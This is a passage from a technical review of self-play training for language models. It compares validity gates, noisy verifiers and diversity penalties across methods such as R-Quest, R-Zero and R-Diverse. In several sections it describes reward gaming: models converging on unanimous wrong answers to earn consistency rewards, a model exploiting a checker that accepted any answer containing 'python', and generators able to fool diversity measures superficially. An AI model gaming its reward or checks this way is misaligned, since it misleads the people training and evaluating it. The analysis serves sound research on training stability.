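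In the twin task without the gate, responders with the self-consistency reward fell below their starting point, but those with the grounded reward stayed close to it. So the claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate holds for the Python runs but not for the twin task. Pu and colleagues explain that the artificial language already does what the gate would do, because its expressions can't have ambiguous values. If they are right, a grounded reward needs tasks with definite answers, and an explicit filter is only one way to provide them.

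The twin results also give less evidence that the gate improves learning. The test had 150 questions, so each accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. One ungated run with a grounded reward reached 0.58, only 2 percentage points (three questions) below the weakest gated run.

Pu and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each version, and they give no error bars. The only random seed they list controls which invalid programs leak through the gate in a later test. Chance is unlikely to explain the Python contrast, since all three gated runs scored at least 0.67 and all four ungated runs scored below 0.01. But the difference between 0.67 and 0.71 could easily come from variation between runs.

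The runs also tested a narrow range of rewards. All seven rewarded the generator for failure, and none penalised it for invalid programs as Absolute Zero does. Adding that penalty with the gate off would test whether a reward can discourage the generator from writing such programs. The penalty might still fail, because an invalid program would remain in the pool after the generator was penalised for it.

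### False consensus and ambiguous programs

Under the self-consistency reward, the responder can collapse by converging on wrong answers. If the correct answer is 9, but 12 of 16 answers are 7 and only two are 9, each 7 earns 0.75 and each 9 earns 0.125, so GRPO moves the responder further towards 7. Once all 16 answers are 7, they all earn 1, and the rewards for that task no longer change the responder.

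Pu and colleagues measured how far the responder's self-consistency reward exceeded its true accuracy. Without the gate, the difference reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps in the Python runs, meaning the responder's answers almost always agreed with each other and were almost never correct. With the gate, the difference stayed much smaller.

The gate doesn't change the reward, so a unanimous wrong answer to a valid program still earns 1. The gate probably helps because wrong answers to valid programs tend to differ from one another, while correct answers all match. An invalid program has no correct answer, and a responder that gave every such program the same stock reply would earn the full reward.

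A grounded reward also fails when a program's output varies between runs. Suppose a program puts three words in a set, turns the set into a list and prints the list. Python can order the words differently on each run, so the recorded output is only one of several possible outputs. If all six orders were equally likely, a responder that always gave a possible output would still be marked wrong five times in six.

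Without the gate, programs like this filled the training pool. Their outputs depended on random ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects such as changes to stored data. The generator's reward encourages such programs, since the one that lists three words would earn the generator about 0.83. Absolute Zero's difficulty rule would give the same reward, because the pass rate is neither 0 nor 1. Even with the gate, two runs of this program would agree one time in six, and it would then enter the pool with an arbitrary answer.

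Ambiguous programs explain why the responder stops improving, but they don't fully explain why its accuracy falls from 14% to below 1%, since purely random rewards shouldn't push it consistently towards worse answers. The responder may have learned habits that earn rewards on strange programs but fail on ordinary ones. Pu and colleagues don't test this.

### When access to the truth speeds up collapse

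The Python run without the gate, in which the responder was rewarded for self-consistency, collapsed sooner when the generator's reward used the interpreter's output than when it used the generator's own claim. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded generator writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the responder's answers to agree. True outputs affect what the generator writes but don't correct the responder, whose reward still depends only on agreement.

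But clean programs can't be the whole explanation. With the gate on, the responder trained on only valid programs with the same pair of rewards, and its accuracy reached 0.67. Pu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks producing false consensus fastest.

Another possible explanation is how the generators are rewarded. The grounded generator earns the maximum reward when the responder's answers all agree on the same wrong output, so it learns to write more programs that produce that mistake. Training on those programs then makes the responder more likely to repeat it. A generator scored against its own claims can earn the maximum more easily by claiming a wrong output for any program the responder understands, so it has less incentive to search for the responder's mistakes.

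The only evidence for the paradox is a difference in how quickly two Python runs collapsed, and both ended near zero. Repeated runs would show whether that difference is reliable. On the twin task, the grounded generator's responder finished at 0.38 and the other generator's at 0.18, so access to the truth was associated with less damage there.

### How much can leak through

Pu and colleagues then admitted every valid program and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs that failed the execution check, testing seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. These runs used the self-consistency reward and scored the generator against its own claims.

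At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the responder's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% and 0.004 at 40%. The reward therefore became much less reliable at a leak rate well below the one at which the responder failed on new tasks of the same kind.

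The failure showed up later in a broader average that also covered easier tasks and tasks of other kinds. At a 40% leak rate, this average was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak rate. But it reached 0.619 with the strict gate, so comparing the 40% run with the strict one would have shown that almost all the improvement was missing.

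The leak rate isn't the share of invalid programs in the pool. If a fraction $v$ of the generator's programs fail the check, and nothing else affects admission, the invalid share of new entries is

$$\frac{\varepsilon v}{1-v+\varepsilon v}$$

If a filter accepts every valid program and 20% of invalid ones, invalid programs make up about 17% of the accepted data when half the generated programs are invalid, and 64% when nine in ten are. The same filter can therefore let in much more bad data as the generator gets worse. A generator that is rewarded more for invalid programs than for valid ones will tend to produce more invalid programs.

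Pu and colleagues also tested whether leakage is harmless once the responder has learned the basics. They used the strict gate for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 5%. Accuracy matched the run that kept the strict gate until about step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 the accuracies were 0.481 and 0.686.

This looks like delayed damage, but that doesn't fit well with the earlier test, in which a model trained with the same 5% leakage from the start ended at 0.668. The 150 steps of cleaner data apparently made the outcome worse. Relaxing the gate late might be especially harmful, but ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation. If runs vary that much, the sweep can't locate the point of collapse precisely, although the fall from 0.651 to 0.004 is too large to dismiss easily.

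### The cost of strictness

The strict gate gave the best results in the sweep, but the supply of new tasks nearly ran out. Late in training, only about 0.7% of the generator's outputs entered the pool. Each step produced 128 outputs, so if all of them were candidates, the pool gained about one new task per step.

In the run with grounded rewards for both roles, the responder improved quickly for the first 160 steps, while new tasks were still arriving. It then improved more slowly, mostly by practising on tasks already in the pool, until learning stalled at about step 440.

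The execution check doesn't seem to explain most of the rejections, because the admitted share stayed flat as the leak rate rose from 0 to 20%. If most rejected programs had failed to run, letting in one in five of them should have raised the share well above 1%. Pu and colleagues conclude that the main limit was the requirement that a task's difficulty match the responder's level. Their formal definition of the gate doesn't include this requirement, so it is unclear how strictly they applied it or how much a wider difficulty range would help. They suggest occasionally adding outside tasks or planning the order of tasks better, instead of loosening the validity check.

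### Noisy checkers on fixed data

Studies with fixed prompts have found that training can tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers at a rate TPR and wrong ones at a rate FPR. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

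A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. Write $w$ for the probability that the responder's answer is wrong, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards. In a simplified model of GRPO, this probability changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, $w$ falls towards zero, and errors only slow learning down. If $J$ is zero, there is no consistent change, and if $J$ is negative, the responder gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python coding with random errors in the reward.

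Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a particularly mild form of noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers, which turns the group's advantages $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $q$, the average signal is $(1-2q)A$, so reversing 20% of groups leaves 60% of the signal.

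When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of up to 20% of groups, the trained model stayed within 1 point of the noise-free score of 0.890. It stayed within about 2 points at 30%, but performance fell sharply from 40%. These are averages over three to six runs per setting, and the 95% interval at 20% noise ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the results of single answers seemed to do more harm. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 for single answers and 0.891 for whole groups, though the single-answer figure came from only two runs.

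Pu and colleagues use these studies to argue that the self-play loop makes noise more damaging than it would be on fixed tasks. If the gate counts as a checker of programs, its $J$ is $1-\varepsilon$, which is still 0.6 at the leak rate where accuracy collapsed.

The comparison mixes two different kinds of error. In Rad and colleagues' theory, $J$ describes how well the reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, but in the leak test it describes how well the gate distinguishes valid programs from invalid ones. That test rewarded the responder for agreement, so when most answers are wrong in the same way, wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones. The reward's $J$ is then effectively negative, and the theory also predicts collapse. Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates may change during training, in which case $J$ gives only the current direction of learning.

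The two kinds of noise also differ in how long they last. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem that received reversed rewards once would usually receive correct ones later. An invalid program in the pool can mislead the responder every time it comes up. A fair test of the loop's effect would freeze the contaminated pool from a self-play run, train a fresh responder on it, and compare the result with continued self-play at the same level of contamination.

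Even on fixed data, a low checker error rate doesn't guarantee stability. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic using a checker with deliberately added errors. Random errors only delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", a model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" did less harm, because the model could add that word and still do the arithmetic. The "python" error was rare at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the collapse.

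*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) finds a similar pattern across 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers can cause collapse if the model learns how to produce them. In a co-evolving loop, the generator can also learn to write prompts that lead to wrongly accepted answers.

Tolerance also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Pu and colleagues tested only one Qwen model, so another model might collapse at a different leak rate, or even with the strict gate.

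### What a gate leaves to the reward

A gate that admits only valid prompts doesn't ensure that the majority answer to them is correct. Models trained on fixed sets of questions, with their own majority answers as labels, can do well when the sets are small. But in the large-scale experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable runs had failed after about 1,000 steps. In one run with majority voting, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% over some 260 steps, while the reward that the model was maximising kept rising. No generator was writing bad questions in these runs. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, so their gated runs with self-consistency rewards may not have been long enough to show the same failure.

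A gate can do more if it checks the answer as well as the question. In another method that Gupta and Joshi review, the majority answer counts only if Lean verifies a proof of it. Across three models and nine benchmarks, this method did about as well as training with known answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison). R-Quest's gate relies on the responder's votes about validity, so it can't give the same assurance that answers are correct.

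Verifying the answers doesn't guarantee useful problems. In the Lean experiments of Bailey and colleagues, the generator without a guide drifted into writing disjunctions, although the compiler checked every proof. Reliable checking seems to have kept the responder from collapsing, but it didn't reward the generator for writing better problems. Pu and colleagues suggest combining a gate with a guide.

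The reward can rank valid tasks by difficulty or relevance, and a grounded reward can prevent false consensus on tasks with definite answers. But the reward can't supply a correct answer for a program whose output changes from run to run. Such a program needs to be repaired, for example by putting the words in a fixed order, or left out.

Filtering out tasks is a good remedy only when the check is accurate. Gupta and Joshi report a case where only 25% to 39% of the answers an automatic tool accepted were correct. Using the tool's verdicts to weight votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using them as a strict filter made training worse. Pu and colleagues filter by executing Python, which is much more reliable. No equivalent test exists for a request such as a letter of condolence, so their results don't show that a strict filter would stabilise preference training.

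## Why do generators repeat themselves, and do diversity penalties prevent it?

A gate that checks prompts one at a time can't detect repetition, because that requires comparing each prompt with others.

The tendency to repeat comes from the generator's objective. Suppose a share $p_k$ of its questions belong to type $k$, and questions of that type earn an average reward of $r_k$. The generator's expected reward is

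$$\sum_k p_k r_k$$

This sum is largest when every question belongs to the type with the highest reward, so a generator that writes ten types of question well gets no more reward than one that writes only that type.

GRPO moves the generator towards the best type even when its lead is tiny. If four questions in a group earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, dividing by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A type that does well early by chance also becomes more common and so gets more opportunities to earn reward, while a type the generator has stopped writing gets none.

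*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured a related narrowing in Absolute Zero's coding loop. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell during training for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. This mechanism would produce less varied wording, but less varied wording doesn't prove that the tasks themselves became less varied.

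The difficulty reward works against repetition to some extent. Once the responder reliably answers one type of question, that type earns less reward, and the generator does better with another. But if the responder then gets worse at the first type, the reward for it recovers and the generator can return to it. A penalty that compares questions only within a batch, like R-Zero's, can't prevent this, because repeating an earlier batch word for word would incur the same penalty as before.

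*R-Diverse* tested for this recycling by showing GPT-4o each new question alongside the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share that GPT-4o called duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Those levels are probably too high, because GPT-4o was told to favour "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two problems that use the same core technique. Part of the rise may also come from having more earlier questions to match each round. But under R-Diverse's own method, the share fell from 59% to 53% even though the record of earlier questions was growing there too.

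*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the narrowing with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. It grouped a set of competition problems into 128 clusters by embedding and assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters, and R-Zero's into 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, more than a third of the total. Measured by entropy, R-Zero's questions were as concentrated as if spread evenly over 13 clusters, compared with 31 for the untrained model.

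The large cluster consists almost entirely of questions asking for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another. One of the five that Mishra prints asks when $x^n+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$, which never happens. If $x$ is a non-real cube root of 1, then $x^2+x+1$ is zero, but $x^n+1$ is not, because $x^n$ can equal only 1, $x$ or $x^2$. Changing the details of a sound template can therefore produce an unanswerable question.

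### What word overlap misses

BLEU, R-Zero's measure of word overlap, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Consider these two questions:

> A baker has fewer than 35 rolls. If she packs them five to a box, three are left over. If she packs them seven to a box, two are left over. How many rolls does she have?

> Find the smallest positive integer that gives remainder 4 when divided by 9 and remainder 6 when divided by 11.

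The questions have no words in common, so BLEU scores them as completely different. But both can be solved by listing the numbers that leave one of the remainders, then looking for one that also leaves the other. BLEU can also score questions as similar when they need different methods, as with "How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 7?" and "How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are perfect squares?"

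To see how much repetition BLEU misses, Li and colleagues took 200 questions that had passed R-Zero's filter in round five and used GPT-5.6 Sol to group those with the same mathematical structure. Three types accounted for 119 of the 200 questions (59.5%). R-Zero's clustering method split the largest type into 22 clusters.

That type must contain at least 40 of the 119 questions, which is 20% of the sample. A penalty based on the whole type would be at least 0.20 per question. If the type had exactly 40 questions, spread evenly over 22 clusters, the penalty would be about 0.009. The audit covered the filtered pool, not the batches on which R-Zero calculates its penalty, so these figures show only roughly how much splitting a type across clusters can weaken the penalty.

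For example, suppose one type earns a difficulty reward of 1 and many rarer types earn 0.6 each. If the penalty equals the type's share of the batch, the favoured type loses its advantage when it reaches 40%, because $1-0.4=0.6$. But if the clustering splits that type evenly into 22 parts, the penalty never exceeds $1/22$, or about 0.045. The favoured type then earns about 0.955 even when it fills the batch, so the generator has no incentive to write anything else.

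Even with a perfect similarity measure, the penalty in the same example only reduces the incentive to repeat. The favoured type can still take up 40% of the batch before another type becomes more rewarding.

Li and colleagues also found that the combined share of the five largest question types in the responder's training data rose from 17.0% in round one to 69.0% in round five. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the questions into types one by one. Because the order of the questions could affect the result, Li and colleagues averaged the results from three random orders. The shares still depend on which questions the model grouped together.

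*R-Diverse* found that R-Zero's penalty fell steadily during training, while repetition rose both within and between rounds. Anyone monitoring only the penalty would have concluded that the questions were becoming more varied.

### R-Diverse's memory of past questions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's loop but changes both how it measures similarity and which questions it compares. It measures similarity in three steps:

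1. **Translate.** A 7-billion-parameter coding model turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The question's numbers become inputs, and neutral names such as $x$ replace apples or speeds.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns the function into an embedding.
3. **Compare.** The cosine between two embeddings gives their similarity, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

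For the baker and remainder questions, both functions would search for a number that leaves two given remainders, so their embeddings should be close.

R-Diverse compares each question with others in its batch and with a memory of questions from earlier rounds that passed the agreement filter. If $\hat{p}$ is the agreement rate, the generator's reward is

$$r = \min(\hat{p},\,1-\hat{p}) - P_{\text{batch}} - P_{\text{memory}}$$

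$P_{\text{batch}}$ is R-Zero's repetition penalty, except that the clusters now come from the functions. The memory penalty uses the similarity to the closest remembered question, $s_{\max}$, and the average similarity to all of them, $s_{\text{mean}}$:

$$P_{\text{memory}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,s_{\max}-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,s_{\text{mean}}-0.25)$$

The first term discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages returning to a crowded area. For example, a question with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and an average similarity of 0.45 is penalized by $0.2+0.1=0.3$. The difficulty reward is at most 0.5, so its net reward is at most 0.2.

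The memory penalty doesn't fully remove the incentive to copy. An exact copy of one old question loses only 0.25 if its average similarity to the rest is 0.25 or less. If the copy has an agreement rate of one half and no similar questions in its batch, it still earns about 0.25, while a completely new question with an agreement rate of 0.9 earns only 0.1.

R-Diverse also changes the responder's training by taking 30% of its questions from memory, so that it keeps practising older skills. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics average rose in every round and reached 52.59 in round five. R-Zero peaked at 49.07 in round three and fell to 42.9 by round five. The experiments that removed parts of the method help to show where the gain came from:

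| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.59 |
| No replay of old questions | 51.18 |
| No penalty for average similarity | 50.64 |
| No penalty for closest similarity | 50.60 |
| No function-based similarity | 50.50 |
| No memory penalty | 49.88 |
| No memory penalty and no replay | 49.62 |

Compared with the version in the last row, adding the memory penalty alone raises the score by 1.56 points and adding replay alone raises it by 0.26, but adding both raises it by 2.97. *R-Diverse* suggests that replay helps because the penalty keeps changing the kinds of questions the responder sees, which could make it forget earlier ones. The numbers fit that explanation, but the table gives only one score for each version, so part of the extra gain from combining the two may be chance.

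### Novelty for the responder

Two questions can look different and still be equally familiar to the responder. *OCNR*, published in 2026 by Seungyoo Lee and colleagues, therefore measures novelty from the responder's internal representations. It trains a detector to recognise questions like those the responder has trained on, and rewards the generator more for questions the detector does not recognise.

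Li and colleagues' reimplementation represents each question by the average of the responder's final-layer activations. The detector learns a single centre for these representations and scores each question's novelty by its distance from that centre. The generator's reward is R-Zero's reward plus 0.3 times this score. In each round, the generator writes twice the usual number of questions so that the detector can compare those used for training with those held back.

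A single centre is a crude summary of what the responder has seen. If past questions form one group in algebra and another in geometry, the centre may lie between them, far from both. A new question about probability could then be closer to the centre than algebra questions the responder has practised many times. *OCNR* reports that the method prevents the decline and allows improvement over many more rounds, but the benefit was smaller in the reimplementation.

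### Rewarding distance between embeddings

*OpenSIR* gives the generator a direct reward for distance. Every correctly formatted question joins a growing pool, and a new question's diversity score is its distance from the nearest question in the pool:

$$d(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{pool}} \big(1-\cos(e_x, e_{x'})\big)$$

Here $e_x$ is the embedding of question $x$. The generator's reward adds this score to scores for the share of matching answers, the length of the solutions and correct formatting. The combined score also determines which questions the responder trains on, so diversity directly affects the training data.

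*OpenSIR* tested the diversity score on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 25.58 | 14.31 | – |
| Without the diversity score | 26.84 | 14.52 | 3,328 |
| With the diversity score | 29.57 | 17.02 | 5,914 |

The diversity score accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in mathematics and nearly all of it in general reasoning. This is some of the best evidence that diversity helps, because the gain is fairly large and *OpenSIR* used three random seeds for each experiment. The number of concepts is a less reliable measure, since it depends on how finely someone divides mathematics into concepts.

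The benefit didn't last indefinitely. In one longer run, accuracy rose to 33.5% by step 300 and then levelled off. By then, the questions covered a narrower range of topics and difficulties, possibly because the pool only grows, so new questions tend to be closer to something already in it. Differences in the diversity score may then become too small to matter compared with the other parts of the reward.

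Mishra's method, Prism, uses the 128 clusters to reward questions from neglected areas. It keeps a running count $n_c$ of recent questions in each cluster and carries the counts over between rounds. If $\bar{n}$ is the average count, the reward is

$$r = g(\hat{p})\left(1+5e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}\right)$$

The difficulty factor $g$ peaks at an agreement rate of 0.75 and is zero below 0.5 or above 0.9. The reward for a question is six times its difficulty factor in an empty cluster, about 2.8 times in an average cluster, and barely more than the factor itself in a very crowded one. Prism's questions covered 107 clusters, with the same entropy as an even spread over about 56.

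### Comparing questions in pairs

To check for repetition, R-Quest prompts a frozen copy of the base model with two questions and asks whether they are variations of the same exercise. Questions count as variations if they differ only in numbers or wording, but not if all they share is a broad topic.

R-Quest compares each question with $K=8$ others chosen at random from the batch, and a question passes only if none of the eight is the same type. For a batch of 2,048 questions, this takes about 16,000 judgments, while comparing every pair would take about 2.1 million. Comparing every pair would also be very strict, because a question would fail if even one other question in the batch was the same type.

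If a fraction $p$ of the other questions are the same type, the probability of passing is approximately

$$(1-p)^K$$

A question therefore passes about 43% of the time when a tenth of the batch is the same type, but only 6% when three tenths are. Questions usually pass only when their type is rare, although the model never counts the types. A question that fails gets no difficulty reward.

The formula also shows how the model's mistakes accumulate. If it wrongly reports a match in 5% of comparisons, a new question has a 34% chance of failing at least one of its eight comparisons. With 16 comparisons, the chance rises to 56%.

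This check reduced repetition. In round five, the five largest question types made up 24.0% of R-Quest's training questions, compared with 69.0% of R-Zero's. However, R-Quest compares questions only within a batch, so a generator could still return to types from earlier rounds. The check also affects only the generator's reward and doesn't remove repeated questions from the training pool.

### The methods compared

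Li and colleagues compared R-Quest with R-Zero, OCNR and R-Diverse on the same base models and benchmarks. Each figure below is the best average from five rounds:

| Method | Qwen3-4B: mathematics | Qwen3-4B: coding | Qwen3-4B: general reasoning | OctoThinker-3B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.17 | 58.79 | 28.79 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 60.28 | 31.56 | 28.12 |
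| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 60.50 | 31.76 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest without validity feedback | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 | – |
| R-Quest without the repetition check | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 | – |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 | 30.69 |

In mathematics, the three methods that target only repetition beat R-Zero by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the Qwen model. On OctoThinker, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama family, R-Diverse beat R-Zero by 0.36 points and OCNR scored slightly below R-Zero. Validity feedback alone gained 1.92 points on Qwen, more than any of the repetition methods, and adding the repetition check gained another 0.62.

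Differences this small could come from a few questions. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, OCNR scored 4.37 points below R-Zero. That result alone lowered OCNR's overall average by 0.62 points, more than its 0.47-point lead.

The comparison also comes from the team that developed R-Quest, and they reimplemented OCNR and R-Diverse from published descriptions. Their version of R-Diverse beat R-Zero by 0.72 points, compared with 3.52 in the original paper. The published description may omit details of the original implementation, or the original gain may have been partly luck. An independent team could help settle this by running each method's own code several times.

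R-Quest also benefited from its labelled questions, so the version without validity feedback is a fairer comparison for the repetition check. That version collapsed late in training, which suggests that reducing repetition isn't enough to keep training stable.

None of these comparisons fully isolates the harm from repetition, because a diversity reward can also change how difficult, long or valid the questions are. A more direct test would be to train two responders on the same number of valid questions of similar difficulty, one with only a few types of question and the other with many.

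### Superficial and bizarre variety

Every method here rewards a measurement of diversity, and a generator can improve the measurement without writing more useful questions. BLEU shows how easily this happens, because new wording is enough. The other measures are harder to satisfy superficially, but each leaves some room for it:

| Measure | Change that could make an old exercise seem new |
|---|---|
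| BLEU within a batch | New wording |
| R-Diverse's function similarity | An unnecessary extra calculation |
| OCNR's distance from a centre | Unusual vocabulary or formatting |
| Embedding distance in OpenSIR and Prism | A story about a different subject |
| R-Quest's pairwise comparison | An added condition that hardly affects the solution |

The papers don't show a generator learning to exploit these possible weaknesses. But their evidence of diversity often comes from the same measure they reward. Mishra, for example, counts Prism's clusters in the embedding space that Prism's reward uses, and recommends checking the result with an independent measure. *R-Diverse* used GPT-4o as a separate judge, but selected the old questions GPT-4o saw with its own similarity measure. If the generator had found a way to hide repeated questions from that measure, GPT-4o might never have seen the closest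 matches.

The printed examples also give reasons for caution. One of Mishra's five examples of Prism's variety is a problem about counting the arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" that have no two vowels next to each other. *R-Diverse* prints three versions of the same question as an example of repetition. Another Prism example, a triangle problem, uses $E$ for two different points.

A diversity measure can also favour nonsense, because a bizarre question is unlike sensible ones. *R-Diverse* prints a round-five question, attributed to R-Zero's framework, that uses an invented term, "super-divisible". A positive integer $n$ is super-divisible if, for every divisor $d$ of $n$, dividing $\phi(n)$ by $d$ leaves a prime remainder, where $\phi(n)$ is a standard function in number theory. But 1 divides every integer, and dividing by 1 always leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so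 no number is super-divisible and the question has no answer.

R-Diverse's penalty would probably treat this question as new, although it didn't cause it. R-Diverse instructs its coding model to work out the likely intention behind a flawed question and write a function for that instead. The similarity score is then based on the repaired question, while the responder trains on the flawed one.

How a method combines its rewards affects how much reward a nonsensical question can receive. *OpenSIR* adds the scores together, so a question whose answers almost never agree can still gain reward for being unusual and producing long solutions. Prism sets the whole reward to zero if the agreement rate is outside the accepted range. But a flawed question can still have an intermediate agreement rate, so only a validity check like R-Quest's addresses the problem directly.

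### The cost of more diversity

Variety can increase without reducing validity. Human annotators judged 47 of 50 *OpenSIR* questions valid after 200 training steps, compared with fewer than half at the start. The reward for matching answers probably helped, since many early invalid questions lacked necessary information and produced inconsistent answers. But the reward also discouraged some valid topics that were difficult for the model, such as geometric series.

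*R-Diverse* found little conflict between diversity and difficulty. In each round, the responder that the generator trained against answered between 47% and 50.5% of the new questions correctly, judged against GPT-4o's answers. The untrained model's score fell from 47.5% on the round-one questions to 39.0% on the round-five questions, so the questions seem to have become harder. But flawed questions can also lower these scores, and the test doesn't distinguish them from difficult ones.

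Too much pressure for variety can still do harm. When Li and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 8 to 16, the five largest types fell from 30.0% to 16.8% of the training questions in round four, but the responder scored lower throughout the five rounds. They attribute this to the stricter check removing harder variations of familiar exercises, which the responder still needs. With 16 comparisons, a question passes only 44% of the time even if just 5% of the batch is the same type. More comparisons also make mistaken matches more likely, which would add to the problem.

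Mishra reports a similar pattern for Prism. Raising the weight of the diversity bonus from 1 to 5 increased accuracy on 500 competition problems from 78.32% to 81.02%, but raising it to 8 lowered accuracy to 78.80%. The sampling error for a score near 80% on 500 problems is about 1.8 points, so these results are weak evidence for any particular setting.

Most of these experiments trained on mathematics, and some of the methods would carry over to preference training better than others. *R-Diverse* acknowledges that its approach may not work for tasks that are hard to express as code, which would include most requests for advice or letters. Embeddings and pairwise comparisons can handle any text, but it is less clear what should count as repetition. Requests for a condolence letter to a close friend and one to a former employer look like the same exercise, but the letters need different tones.

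## Does freezing, separating or restricting the generator prevent drift?

A repetition penalty pushes the generator to vary its prompts, but superficial changes may be enough to avoid the penalty. Another approach is to limit how the generator learns or writes, whatever its reward is. Freezing is the strictest limit, because a generator that is never updated can't drift toward prompts that earn more reward.

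### Freezing the generator

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* compares Absolute Zero's standard 3-billion-parameter loop with a version that skips every update in the generator's role. Entropy stayed higher without those updates. The paper's likely explanation is that the standard loop updates the same weights for both roles, which speeds up the loss of entropy. Changing the difficulty reward to one that peaks at a 50% pass rate had little effect on entropy and lowered validation accuracy by 2%.

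This is only indirect evidence about drift. The same model writes the prompts and responds to them, so training it as a responder still changes the weights it uses to write prompts. The entropy measure also covers the whole model. Higher entropy doesn't mean that the prompts were more useful or that the responder learned more.

*OpenSIR* tested how freezing the generator in its initial state affects the responder. The responder's mathematics average rose from 25.58 to 25.89, compared with 29.57 when both roles trained. Its general-reasoning average fell slightly to 14.27. Freezing the generator therefore removed nearly all the benefit of self-play.

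The reason is probably that the generator never learned to write sound questions. Fewer than half of its first questions were valid, and a frozen generator keeps its initial faults. The responder doesn't seem to have run out of difficult questions. If it had, its answers should have agreed more often than in the full method, but the average agreement rate was lower (64.6% against 72.2%) and varied almost four times as much.

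Freezing did less damage where the generator had more help at the start. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, describe PasoDoble, whose generator reads a passage from a mathematics corpus and writes a question with an answer. Both roles first learn the required format from examples. During self-play, the generator earns more for harder questions, but nothing if the responder matches its answer 20% of the time or less. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

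| Model | After format training | Frozen generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.01 | 9.11 | 12.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.14 | 21.55 | 22.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.24 | 24.01 | 26.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.63 | 36.05 | 38.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.19 | 32.73 | 33.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.54 | 46.84 | 51.23 |

All six models did worse with a frozen generator. If freezing made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 64. But the models with frozen generators kept between 51% and 91% of the improvement, perhaps because the passages give even an untrained generator varied material to work from.

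A frozen generator can also run out of useful prompts, because it can keep writing new ones but can't learn to make them harder. When Lu and colleagues froze the generator in their search experiments, the responder's training reward levelled off near 0.9. At pass rates that high, all the answers in many groups get the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Bailey and colleagues' frozen Lean generator reached the same limit.

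### Training the generator first

In DARC, Fan and colleagues train the generator first and freeze it before the responder starts training. They blame the instability of coupled training on a difficulty target that moves as the responder improves, and on majority answers that reinforce the responder's mistakes.

To keep the target still, DARC measures difficulty with a model that never changes:

1. **Set a target.** The generator receives a document and a target pass rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, for easy, medium or hard. It writes eight candidate questions.
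2. **Check the source.** A language model judges whether each question is grounded in the document. A question that fails gets a reward of −1.
3. **Measure difficulty.** A frozen base model answers each remaining question several times without seeing the document. The reference answer is the one the same model gives most often when it can read the document.
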